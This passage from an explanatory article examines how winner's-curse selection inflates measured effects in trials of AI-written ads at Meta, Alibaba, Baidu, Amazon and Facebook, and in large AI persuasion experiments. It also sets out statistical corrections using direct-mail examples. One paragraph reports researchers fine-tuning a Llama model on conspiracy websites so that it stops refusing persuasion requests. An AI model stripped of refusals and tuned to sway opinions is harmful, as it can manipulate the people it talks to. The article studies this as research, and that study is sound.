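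At most half of the 40 AI versions beat the human average, and the simulation figures imply that the 30 AI versions in the simulation averaged only about 5% above it. The 45.1% figure is therefore the result for the best email the whole process found. A company that sent one AI email without testing it should expect a gain closer to 5%, and could easily do worse than the human average. The human emails were Meta's usual ones, so the test doesn't show what ten copywriters would have produced if Meta had asked them for ideas as different from one another as possible.

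One side can write the most popular ad while the other does better on average. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared two AI ads with two human ones, each pair written for people with a particular personality trait. The totals were almost even, with the AI ads getting 51.14% of the clicks. But the most popular single ad was human, with about 32%, while the other human ad got only 17%.

### When lucky winners become training data

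*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger comparison at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Chen and colleagues generated several AI titles for each of a million products and showed them to shoppers alongside the human title for two weeks. The more AI titles a product had, the more likely at least one was to get a higher click rate than the human title. They took this as a sign that variety helps.

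Chance would produce the same pattern. If *k* AI titles and the human title are all equally good, the probability that at least one AI title beats the human one is *k*/(*k* + 1), ignoring ties. That is one half with one AI title and five sixths with five. The share of individual AI titles that beat the human one fell from 41.0% to 25.9% as the number of AI titles per product rose, so most of the extra titles were poor.

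The team then trained a model on 50,000 of the winning titles, paired with the human titles they had beaten. In a new test, the trained model's titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise, because many of the supposed winners came from products with few views. When they trained separate models on different parts of the data, the one trained on products with up to 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for the one trained on products with more than 500 views.

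To fix this, they ran the whole test twice at the same time on separate groups of shoppers. A title that beat the human one in both groups counted fully in training, and one that won in only one group counted half. They also gave more weight to larger leads and found a better way to generate varied titles. The final model wrote only one title for each of a million new products, so nobody could afterwards select the titles that had done well by chance. In a two-week test, its titles had a 4.76% higher click rate than the human titles.

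After Alibaba rolled the model out to all its traffic, the gain was 1.11%. The final model was the best of five methods in the test, but the test covered a million products, so choosing the best method probably inflated its measured gain only slightly. The full rollout also covered a longer period and may have included different kinds of ad, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed to any one cause. The later figure is the better guide to the model's effect in use.

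### Trials that compare whole systems

A trial can avoid the problem of picking a winning text by comparing everything that two systems produce. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and report it in *RELATE*. They say the industry usually generates texts first and adjusts them to click data afterwards. Their system instead trains the language model directly on a reward model's predictions, along with rewards for quality and variety. It raised the share of ad views that led to a purchase or other final action by 9.19% compared with Baidu's existing system.

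Jiang and colleagues ran the clearest trial of this kind, on a Facebook tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two language models for ten weeks in early 2024. One model was trained to imitate good ads, and the other, AdLlama, was trained the same way and then trained further with the reward model described above. Jiang and colleagues counted the clicks on all the direct-response ads each advertiser created during the trial, whether or not the advertiser used the suggestions.

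Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 0.7% to 13%. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a larger increase of about 13%, from 3.04% to 3.44%.

Best-of-k selection did not inflate the 6.7% gain, because the trial compared two models and counted the poor ads along with the good ones. The significance filter may still have inflated it, since the *p*-value was 0.03 and a smaller effect would have missed the usual threshold. If new models of this kind typically change the click rate by about 3% in either direction, the shrinkage formula would cut the measured gain by about half.

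Better wording may not explain all of AdLlama's extra clicks. Advertisers who used it created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Facebook's delivery system shows the better-performing versions more often. Some of the extra clicks could therefore have come from giving that system more versions to choose from. This would be a real gain for the advertisers, like the advantage of choosing from 40 emails instead of ten.

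AdLlama's 6.7% comes from comparing two AI models across thousands of businesses, while the 45.1% comes from comparing the best AI text with the best human text in one email campaign. The AdLlama trial had no group without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show how AI ads compare with human ones.

### A search-advertising test in two rounds

In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) tested AI copy for the small text ads beside search results. Their system, developed at Amazon, writes a separate ad for each search phrase, such as "wireless headphones for gym". The comparison ads used standard wording for a whole product category. The team measured the click rate in two rounds, and the changes below are in percentage points.

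| Round | Search phrases | Change on phones | Change on computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | +1.21 (*p* = 0.055) | +0.38 (*p* = 0.269) |
| Second | 10,000 | +0.04 (*p* = 0.234) | +0.24 (*p* = 0.110) |

The gain on phones almost disappeared in the second round. The first result may have been lucky, but the system had also changed between rounds. Liu and colleagues had changed how it looked up products, after finding that about 10% of its ads didn't match what the shop was selling. They had also added more phrases such as "Buy Now" and put the customer's search words into more of the ads. They did this partly on the search company's advice and partly because the ads that succeeded in the first round had these features, although those results were noisy.

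The paper even describes the comparison ads differently in each round, as "generic" in the first and "template-based" in the second. They may have been the same kind of ad, because an illustration in the paper uses both terms for one example. Because so much changed between the rounds, we can't tell from them whether the first result was inflated or the new ads were less effective.

None of the four changes in click rate is significant at the 5% level, though the paper's summary reports click rates up to 9% higher. The 9% in its results is the increase in clicks on computers, where the ads appeared 12% more often. Both increases are statistically significant, and the cost per click was slightly lower, so the AI ads may well have been worth using. But the extra clicks seem to have come mainly from the search engine showing the ads more often, and the test gives little evidence that people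 who saw an AI ad were more likely to click on it.

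## Are the measured effects of AI on opinions inflated by selection?

Clicks and orders are yes-or-no results, but researchers who study persuasion usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then compare the average ratings of people who received a persuasive text and people who didn't. Selection can inflate these averages just as it inflates response rates. Studies of AI persuasion pick winners at several points, but many measure the winner again on new people.

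### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Most participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position before and afterwards.

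A model's effect is the average final opinion of the people who talked to it, minus the average final opinion of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be less reliable, because extreme first answers regress to the mean. This also happens in the control group, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it out.

By this measure, the average AI conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. That average includes both good and bad models and strategies, so selecting the best performers can't have inflated it. The reported margins of error imply that, after adjusting for people's starting opinions, individual answers vary by roughly 15 points around the average, so one person's change of opinion is very weak evidence about the text that person read. An average over 100 people has a standard error of 1.5 points, and an average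 over 2,000 has one of about a third of a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also single out the best performers. They randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The best set, which was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Thousands of people talked to a model under each set, so the standard error for each was only about 0.16 points. If all eight had been equally good, luck would have put the best only about 0.2 points ahead of the basic one.

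Another comparison is slightly more exposed to selection. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.50 points. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this with the 1.59 points they would expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power, or 3.19 points from a hundred times as much. But the two versions were also the most and least persuasive of the four models in that experiment. If all four had been equally persuasive, the gap between the highest and lowest measured effects would have averaged about 0.6 points. Even subtracting the full 0.6 leaves 2.9 points, which is well above the expected gain from a tenfold increase but below the gain from a hundredfold one.

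### Choosing the best of 12 replies

In the second and third experiments, some of the models used best-of-k selection. At every turn, the model wrote 12 possible replies in the second experiment or 20 in the third, and a reward model picked the one to send. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion.

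The selected replies probably had inflated scores, like the top-scoring emails in Meta's system. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion without those scores, by randomly assigning new participants to a model with or without reply selection and comparing their opinions at the end. These participants' answers had not been used to choose the replies, and the comparison included every conversation, even the ones that went badly.

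| Models | Effect without selection | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Two open models, second experiment | 7.3 points | +2.32 points |
| Developers' own models, second experiment | | −0.08 points |
| Developers' own models, third experiment | | +0.80 points |
| Developers' own models, both experiments | 9.8 points | +0.63 points |

The open models were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the team had trained for ordinary conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that these models gained 2.32 points on a baseline of 7.3, or about a third. The gain was only about 6% for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained themselves. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They add that their method may understate what reply selection can do, because all the candidates in a turn followed the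 same instructions.

The 0.63 is a weighted average that includes the experiment in which selection had no effect. The third experiment alone gives 0.80. The abstract does report a maximum, a 51% increase in persuasiveness from post-training, which seems to refer to the smaller Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. This was the largest gain in nine comparisons of models with and without reply selection across the two experiments, so it is probably partly due to luck. The pooled increase of about a third is a better forecast for another open model.

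### The most persuasive combination

In the preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that an AI combining the best model, instructions, training and use of personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with the average of 9.4. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the estimate is 26.5 points, compared with an average of 15.2.

The winner's curse could easily inflate a figure like this. Suppose the experiments tested 300 combinations on 100 people each, and every combination had the same true effect of 9.4 points. Each measured effect would have a standard error of 1.5 points. A researcher who picked the five combinations with the largest measured effects, then averaged the answers of the same 500 people used to pick them, would report about 13 points instead of 9.4.

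Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by cross-fitting, which means choosing on one part of the data and measuring on another. They fitted a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict the average change of opinion under each combination. The prediction for each conversation came from a forest that had not used that conversation, so a participant who happened to change their mind a great deal couldn't raise their own conversation's prediction. The team then reported the measured effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. In the example with 300 equal combinations, this method would give 9.4 on average.

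The 15.9 still has ordinary sampling error. With 500 conversations and individual answers that vary by 15 points, the 95% range is at least 1.3 points either way. The 15.9 is also an average over several strong combinations, so it doesn't describe a single system that a company could copy.

### Training on the conversations that worked

The team also trained the open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive past conversations, but this didn't clearly increase the effect. The estimated gain was 0.26 points (*p* = 0.23), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7.

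One possible reason is that the team was selecting on noise, though this is an inference that Hackenburg and colleagues don't make. Each conversation's apparent success depended on one participant's change of opinion. If the 9,270 conversations came from a pool of about 56,000, they were roughly the top sixth. Suppose that conversations truly differ in persuasiveness by 2 points, while individual answers vary by 15. The top sixth would then appear about 23 points better than average but truly be only 0.4 points better. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain 0.4 points, which is well within the range of the actual result. If conversations truly differed by 5 points, perfect imitation would gain about 2.4 points, so the explanation depends on the true differences between conversations being small.

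Alibaba's team had similar trouble when it trained a model on product titles that had won with few views. The reward model learned from the same kind of noisy answers, but from failures as well as successes. With tens of thousands of examples, it could pick up patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

Another possible explanation is that successful conversations alone don't show which features made them succeed, so a model trained only on them may copy their tone or length instead. The training clearly changed the models, because the share of their claims that were accurate rose by about 5 percentage points, but it may have changed something that doesn't persuade. The models also already had instructions to use known persuasion strategies, so the examples may have added little.

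In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a partly different result with 835 Americans. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade. Training it further on a collection of persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers' opinions by 73%. They did not sort these arguments by how well they had worked, so the gain may come from teaching the model to write an argument at all.

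Their next stage did depend on selection. They paired arguments for the same claim whenever one had shifted a reader's rating by over two points more than the other, and trained the model to prefer the apparent winner. This produced almost no further change (*p* = 0.81). Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the earlier stage had already used up most of the information in the data, or that the training method doesn't directly reward a change of opinion. Noisy ratings could also have put many pairs in the wrong order. The extra stage may still have helped, since the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to about a third.

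Dalmiere and colleagues chose the ten issues in this experiment because opinions on them had changed most in an earlier study of GPT-4. They measured every model again on these issues against a neutral text, so the choice doesn't bias their results for the ten issues. But it makes the results a poor guide to how far opinions would move on a typical issue.

### A tournament of human persuaders

Selection can also favour the human side of a comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people at persuading strangers through typed messages. To find talented amateurs, they first held a three-week tournament. In four knockout rounds, 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations, and those who seemed most persuasive advanced. The team invited about the top tenth to the main experiment,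 and 87 took part.

The main experiment measured these 87 people in 993 new conversations. The table shows each group's result relative to people who chatted about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | How the team chose them | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | A sample of crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | Top tenth of the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
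| Elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | Staff of a British fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Because the 7.2 comes from new conversations, it doesn't include the luck that helped these people win the tournament. Their tournament scores would let us measure that luck directly, but we can also estimate it. Survivors had about 13 conversations each, so with answers that vary by 15 points, a persuader's average score had a standard error of about 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues put the chance that another selected layperson would beat the AI at 0.09%, which implies that true skill in that group varies by about 2 points. If the same was true of everyone in the tournament, the top tenth would have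 scored about 8 points above the field, with only 1.5 points of that lead due to skill.

Adding those 8 points to a typical layperson's 4.7 gives almost 13, about the same as the AI's effect in the main experiment. A study that ended with the tournament could have reported that the best tenth of laypeople were as persuasive as AI.

The selected laypeople were 2.5 points better than the random ones, so the tournament either identified a real difference or helped to create one. The winners had more practice, twice the hourly pay, larger prizes and four days' notice, any of which could have contributed to their lead.

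Hackenburg and colleagues guard against the same mistake when they look for individuals who might rival AI. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice. After shrinkage, the highest estimate was 9.9 points, still 4 points below the AI's average. Without shrinkage, three of the 318 were significantly above the AI, but if every persuader had been as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results. It would therefore have been wrong to report that three people beat the AI, even though the raw data seemed to show it.

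The AI also benefited from selection, because its instructions to supply facts had won in the 2025 experiments. The team tested them on new people, so any luck in the earlier result can't have carried over. The AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points. The strategy's effect certainly didn't collapse, though this isn't a clean retest because the models and issues had changed.

In a later experiment, the team picked Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best so far, and had it ask new participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

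The experiments also suggest why the AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters. It normally wrote nearly 300 words per message with almost no delay, so it could make far more claims in a conversation. In one version, the team limited it to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before sending them, and its advantage disappeared. That result makes the advantage hard to attribute to a lucky choice of model or instructions.

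### An average over seven studies

An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no such lead. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% range −0.05 to 0.09). The individual results varied much more than chance would explain.

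Hölbling and colleagues don't record whether the researchers selected their texts before testing them, but in three of the seven studies, people chatted with a person or an AI in real time, so there was no finished text to select. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these studies. The researchers paid people to steer quiz takers towards a given answer, right or wrong, and randomly assigned other quiz takers to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same task. Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestion 67.5% of the time and a person's 59.9% of the time. This difference of 7.6 percentage points covers all the conversations, not just the most persuasive ones. Quoting only Claude's 10.3-point lead when it argued for wrong answers, and leaving out its 3.5-point lead for right ones, would introduce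 selection.

The other four studies used fixed messages, so a researcher could have generated many and kept the best. If the researcher chose them by reading them and then tested them on new people, the measured effect would still be unbiased for those messages. But it wouldn't describe what the AI writes on average, and the comparison would favour AI unless the human messages were selected in a similar way. The winner's curse would apply only if the researcher used the same people's answers both to choose the messages and to measure their effect.

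Selection among whole studies is a separate risk, because journals and researchers may prefer striking results. Hölbling and colleagues ran two checks for this. In one, small studies tended to give different results from large ones (*p* = 0.018), while the other showed no sign of missing studies. With only 12 results from seven studies, neither check is very informative. In any case, the average is so close to zero that there is hardly any AI advantage for selection to have inflated.

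The review and the 2026 experiments can both be right. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the studies they included used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More than half of the 12 results came from single messages. The 2026 experiments used newer models in conversations, where the models could present many facts.

### How much do persuasive messages really differ?

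When a researcher does report the best of several messages, how much of its lead is real depends on how much the messages' true effects differ. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) give the best estimate of this spread for political persuasion in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. They obtained every test of candidate advertisements that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests videos in online surveys. There were 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, nearly all from the Democratic side, with more than 500,000 respondents. Respondents saw either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for each candidate.

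Campaigns had no say in which results the researchers could use, so the archive includes the failures. Hewitt and colleagues then separated the variation in measured effects into sampling error and real differences. They estimate that advertisements truly differed by about half of their average effect. The true spread was 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.3 in the 2020 presidential race. (The article's text gives the first figure as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.)

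A campaign choosing among its own advertisements needs the spread within one experiment, which is a little smaller. The next table uses that spread to estimate how much of an advertisement's measured lead over the average is real. The last two columns assume that individual answers vary by 20 or 30 points. Thirty is probably closer for 2018, when the analysis couldn't adjust for respondents' earlier political views.

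| Elections | Average effect | True spread within an experiment | People per advertisement | Share of lead to keep, if answers vary by 20 points | If they vary by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points | 479 | 66% | 46% |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 348 | 11% | 5% |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 717 | 16% | 8% |

In the 2020 races, a campaign should have expected its best advertisement's true lead to be only about a tenth of the measured lead. For the races below the presidency, the data don't rule out that all the advertisements were equally effective.

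Suppose a presidential campaign tested four advertisements, about the average number, and answers varied by 20 points. The advertisement that scored best would show an effect of about 1.7 points, twice the average, but its true effect would be about 1.0 point. The campaign would still gain, because that is about a sixth more than the effect of an advertisement chosen at random. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume, the test would cost about $7,000, excluding the cost of making the extra advertisements. Their simulations suggest that a US Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing advertisements.

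Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether features such as a negative tone, new facts or an ordinary person as the speaker made an advertisement more persuasive. In 39 sets of comparisons, only pushiness had a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every set of elections where they tested it, and it affected how much people liked the candidate but not how they planned to vote. A campaign that studied its most persuasive advertisements from 2018 would therefore have learned little that helped in 2020.

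These figures don't carry over directly to AI text, because opinions on issues move more easily than votes. In the 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. If the spread in AI messages' true effects is also half their average effect, it is about 3 points, and in a test with 500 readers per message, 95% of a measured lead would be real on average. If the spread is only half a point, that share falls to 36%. Using a reward model to choose among replies from the developers' own models produced only a small gain, which may mean that the spread is narrow or that the reward model was weak.

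### Exposed and protected designs

The next table sorts these studies by whether the people who supplied a result had also helped to select it.

| What the researchers report | Example | Does selection inflate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The best of several messages, from the test that picked it | A campaign's winning advertisement in 2020 | Yes, heavily, because true differences were small |
| The largest of several gaps between models | The 3.50 points between two versions of GPT-4o | Slightly, because the groups were large |
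| A persuader's score in the tournament that selected them | The 87 selected laypeople, if judged by their tournament results | Yes, heavily, with about 13 conversations each |
| The average of every conversation | Claude's 7.6-point lead in Liu and colleagues | No |
| Replies that a reward model chose before anyone read them | The gain of 2.32 points for open models | No |
| A winner measured on other people | The 7.2 points for selected laypeople and the 15.9 for the best AI combinations | No |
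| Results on issues chosen for large changes in an earlier study | Dalmiere and colleagues | Not for those issues, but they may overstate the effect on others |

The protected designs prevent bias from choosing among texts, models or people within a study, but researchers could still run several studies and publish the one that worked, or try several analyses of the same data. Both teams led by Hackenburg registered their experiments in advance and reported the methods that failed, which makes such selection less likely. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register theirs, although they say they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

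## How can a winner's effect be measured without the inflation?

A mailer can measure the winner on people whose responses weren't used to choose it, or correct the original figure with a calculation. The first method requires more mail or gives a less precise estimate, and the second relies on assumptions about the packages.

Suppose a mailer sends 10,000 pieces each of a control and three challengers. In the made-up results below, the last column shows the true rates, which the mailer can't see.

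| Package | Orders from first 5,000 | Orders from second 5,000 | Total orders | True orders per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48 | 50 | 98 | 100 |
| A | 50 | 47 | 97 | 95 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 120 | 105 |
| C | 51 | 61 | 112 | 110 |

B wins and leads the control by 22 orders, or 22%. Its true lead is only five orders, and C is the better package.

### Mail the winner again

The most direct remedy is to send B and the control to a fresh sample on the same day and use only the new result. Suppose B brings in 107 orders this time and the control brings in 101, a lead of six. This lead has no upward bias, because the luck that made B the winner doesn't affect how new people respond.

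B's measured lead still has a standard error of about 14 orders, so its true lead could be anywhere from −22 to 34 orders. Multichannel Merchant's *testing testing 123* gives 100 orders as a rule of thumb for statistical significance, and both packages meet it. But a test with about 100 orders per package would reliably detect only a lead of about 43% or more. The 20,000 extra pieces cost $12,000 at 60 cents each, minus what their orders bring in.

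The rollout provides a cheaper fresh sample. If the mailer rolls B out to 500,000 names, it can send the control to a random 50,000 of them. This measures B's lead with a standard error of about five orders per 10,000. If the true lead is five orders per 10,000, the mailer loses only 25 orders by doing this. The result comes too late to plan that rollout but can inform the next budget.

Averaging the old and new leads would keep half of the luck in B's original lead, and repeating the test until B does well again would bring back the selection bias.

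### Split the names before choosing

Sample splitting gets a fresh measurement from the original mailing. The mailer chooses the winner on one half of the names and measures its effect on the other. In the example, B wins in the first half. In the second half, B gets 55 orders and the control gets 50, a lead of ten orders per 10,000 names.

Cross-fitting then swaps the halves. C wins the second half and leads the control in the first by 51 to 48, or six per 10,000. The two leads average eight per 10,000.

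That eight is an estimate of how well the winner of a test with 5,000 pieces per version would do on average. It isn't B's lead, because different packages won in the two halves. A mailer who chooses with all the data will choose slightly better, so the estimate is a slightly low forecast for the overall winner.

Splitting the data needs no extra mail, but it can lead to a worse choice if the mailer rolls out the package that won on half the data. Berman and colleagues give the regret for this case as the earlier formula with the standard error multiplied by √2. For two packages that truly bring 100 and 110 orders, average regret rises from 2.4 to 3.1 orders per 10,000 pieces. Over a rollout of 500,000 pieces, the increase is about 34 orders. It is better to choose with all the data and use cross-fitting only for the forecast.

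The forecast is also less precise than it looks. When the same package wins in both halves, luck has probably helped it in both, so both measurements tend to be high. When different packages win, each is measured in the half where it lost, so both measurements tend to be low. Averaging them therefore removes less noise than it would if they were independent. Berman and colleagues found that the usual intervals around a cross-fitted estimate can be too narrow in small tests of equally good versions.

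### Shrink the lead using past tests

Shrinkage requires a record of past tests, including those the challenger lost, but no new mail and no split. Suppose that, judging from this record, challengers' true leads over the control average zero, with a standard deviation of ten orders. The standard error of B's lead is about 14 orders, so the shrinkage formula keeps one third of the lead, or about seven orders.

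The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread, and a uniform rule also cuts real breakthroughs too severely. Meta's method, Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, tries to fix both problems by trusting large leads more. Mudd and colleagues estimate one spread from past experiments, then adjust it for each new result. When the expected lead is zero, their formula comes to

share to keep = *v* / (*v* + standard error²), where *v* = (measured lead² + past spread²) / 4

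Here is the estimate of B's lead under both rules.

| Assumed spread of true leads | Uniform shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders | 2 | 9 |
| 10 orders | 7 | 9 |
| 20 orders | 15 | 12 |

The hybrid estimate depends much less on the assumed spread. With a spread of ten orders, a challenger that doubled the control's response would keep about 90% of its lead, compared with a quarter under the uniform rule. But the hybrid estimate shrinks a lead more than the uniform rule does when the lead is smaller than about 1.7 times the past spread.

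The hybrid formula's weakness is that it gives extra weight to a lucky result because of that result's own size. If a company's changes never had any effect, the past spread would be zero, and uniform shrinkage would correctly reduce every lead to zero, but the hybrid formula would still keep exactly half of any lead two standard errors above zero.

Mudd and colleagues checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with the same treatment and new participants. They compared each estimate from the first experiment with the result of the second. The uncorrected estimates were off by an average of 0.128 percentage points and the uniformly shrunk ones by 0.112. The hybrid estimates were off by 0.101, about a fifth less than the uncorrected estimates. Some of the error came from noise in the repeat results, which no correction to the first experiment could remove.

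In a shorter version from 2025, Mudd and colleagues also report that the 90% intervals covered the true effect 92% of the time without any correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage. So although shrinkage improved the estimates, the uncorrected intervals already had close to the intended coverage in these experiments.

In their simulations, uniform shrinkage was the best of the three methods and removed the selection bias completely when the assumed average and spread were right. It did badly when true effects were larger than assumed, and when a few effects were enormous it could do worse than no correction. If a company launches changes that do well on both clicks and revenue but corrects only the revenue figure, uniform shrinkage cuts that figure too much when the two measures are closely related. The hybrid method had less bias than the uncorrected estimate in all these situations,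 though its intervals were sometimes wider than necessary.

### Use the runner-up's score

The losing packages' results also help estimate how much luck helped the winner. C brought 112 orders, so B could win only by bringing more than 112. Berman and colleagues describe a method from Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey (2024) that replaces the usual bell curve for B's count with one cut off at the runner-up's count, then finds the true rate at which B's actual count would be the median of that curve.

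With a standard error of ten orders, that true rate is about 115, which puts B 17 orders ahead of the control's measured 98. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

The interval around the adjusted estimate can be very wide. The ordinary 95% interval for B's true count runs from about 100 to 140, while the adjusted one runs from 72 to 139. If C had brought 118 orders instead of 112, the lower end would have been below zero, which is impossible for a count of orders. A narrow win is weak evidence of the winner's true rate, because many different rates could have produced it.

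Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also offer a hybrid interval (unrelated to Meta's hybrid shrinkage). They first calculate a very cautious interval that allows for any of the versions winning, then keep the adjusted interval inside it. In the example, this stops the lower end from falling below about 89. Berman and colleagues found these intervals wider than necessary in their simulations. They propose another method, based on empirical likelihood, that first checks whether the versions are nearly tied and uses a stricter cutoff if they are.

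The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the contest on a computer. For each package, the program draws 10,000 recipients from the original 10,000, allowing repeats. It then picks a new winner and subtracts that package's original count from its new count. The average difference over many repetitions estimates how much selection inflates a winner's count.

For the three challengers, this comes to about six orders, which reduces B's lead to 16. The correction is often too small when the packages are nearly equal, because the program treats the measured gaps between packages as the true gaps. Chance usually makes the measured gaps wider, so too few of the program's repetitions are close contests. Berman and colleagues tested several versions that correct for this, but the results depended on settings the user has to choose.

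### Comparing the answers

| Method | Estimated lead over the control, in orders per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 22 |
| Fresh sample of 10,000 for each package | 6 |
| Sample splitting | 10 |
| Cross-fitting | 8, averaged over B and C |
| Uniform shrinkage with a spread of 10 | 7 |
| Hybrid shrinkage with a spread of 10 | 9 |
| Bootstrap | 16 |
| Adjustment for the runner-up | 17 |
| True lead of B | 5 |

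One set of results isn't enough to rank the methods, because another set could easily have put the fresh sample at −10. Long-run averages are a better guide. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both bias and noise. If all four packages were truly equal, at 100 orders each, four of the methods would perform as follows.

| Method | Average overstatement of the lead | Typical error |
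|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.5 orders | 15 orders |
| Fresh sample of 10,000 for each package | 0 | 14 orders |
| Cross-fitting | 0 | 15 orders |
| Uniform shrinkage with a spread of 10 | 2.8 orders | 5 orders |

Cross-fitting removes the bias but adds so much noise that its typical error is no smaller than the uncorrected figure's. Shrinkage leaves some bias, but its typical error is much smaller. That advantage depends on the packages being as similar as the mailer assumes. If one challenger truly led by 30 orders, the same shrinkage would give an estimate of about ten.

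Berman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared nine methods in simulated tests of two versions, with no method best in every case. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the versions were equally or almost equally effective, but shrinkage and the bootstrap often had a smaller typical error. When the gap between the versions was large, the uncorrected estimate did best, because there was little bias to remove and every correction added noise.

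Those simulations used tests of 20 to 100 people and called a gap "large" if it was 0.8 of the standard deviation between people. With 100 people, that is four standard errors of the difference. To be as clearly ahead in a test of 10,000 pieces per version, a challenger would have to bring in about 165 orders against the control's 100, a lead that few mailers with a good control will ever see.

Berman and colleagues also ran simulations based on real experiments from Optimizely, a website-testing company. They divided 5,700 visitors among two to ten versions, with 82% of versions having no effect. Cross-fitting again had the least bias with few versions, while shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. Choosing the version with the highest uncorrected result always gave the lowest regret.

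### Does a mailer who only wants to choose need a correction?

That last result supports an objection to making these corrections at all. Feit and Berman argue for small tests because a company should choose the version likely to earn the most and roll it out. If every version went to the same number of people, the usual corrections don't change which one ranks first. Uniform shrinkage reduces every estimate by the same proportion, and the bootstrap changes only the forecast. A mailer whose packages cost the same can therefore roll out B without correcting anything.

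The objection fails when the packages differ in cost. If the control costs 60 cents a piece and B costs 66, B has to bring in 10% more orders to match the control's cost per order. Its measured lead of 22% would justify the switch, but a shrunk lead of 7% would not.

It can also fail when the versions went to different numbers of people. Suppose one package draws 15 orders from 1,000 pieces (1.5%) and another draws 130 from 10,000 (1.3%). If packages average 1.0% with a true spread of 0.1 percentage points, shrinkage pulls the first package's rate closer to the average because its smaller test is much noisier. The estimates become about 1.05% for the first package and 1.15% for the second, so the second is likely better despite its lower measured rate.

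Anyone who uses the size of the effect also needs a correction. In the example, a mailer who planned a rollout of 500,000 pieces from B's test result would expect 6,000 orders, get about 5,250, and be left with 750 unsold products. People assessing the risk from a persuasive text need to know how much it changes people's minds, as do readers of a published claim that one text is 22% better than another.

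But correcting a figure can make the decision harder, because, as Berman and colleagues warn, a noisier estimate may leave a company unable to tell whether the challenger beats an established control. The company may therefore want one figure for choosing a package and another for forecasting.

### Get more from each piece

All these corrections matter less if the test is less noisy. A factorial mailing, which varies several features at once, reduces the noise without requiring more recipients.

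Bell, a marketing consultant, describes an email test of 18 features with 150,000 names. His client's team sent 20 versions, each with a different combination of old and new settings. Every feature had its new setting in ten versions and its old setting in the other ten. The team calculated each feature's effect by subtracting the average result of the ten versions with the old setting from the average of the ten with the new one. The other features were balanced across the two groups, so their separate effects cancelled out.

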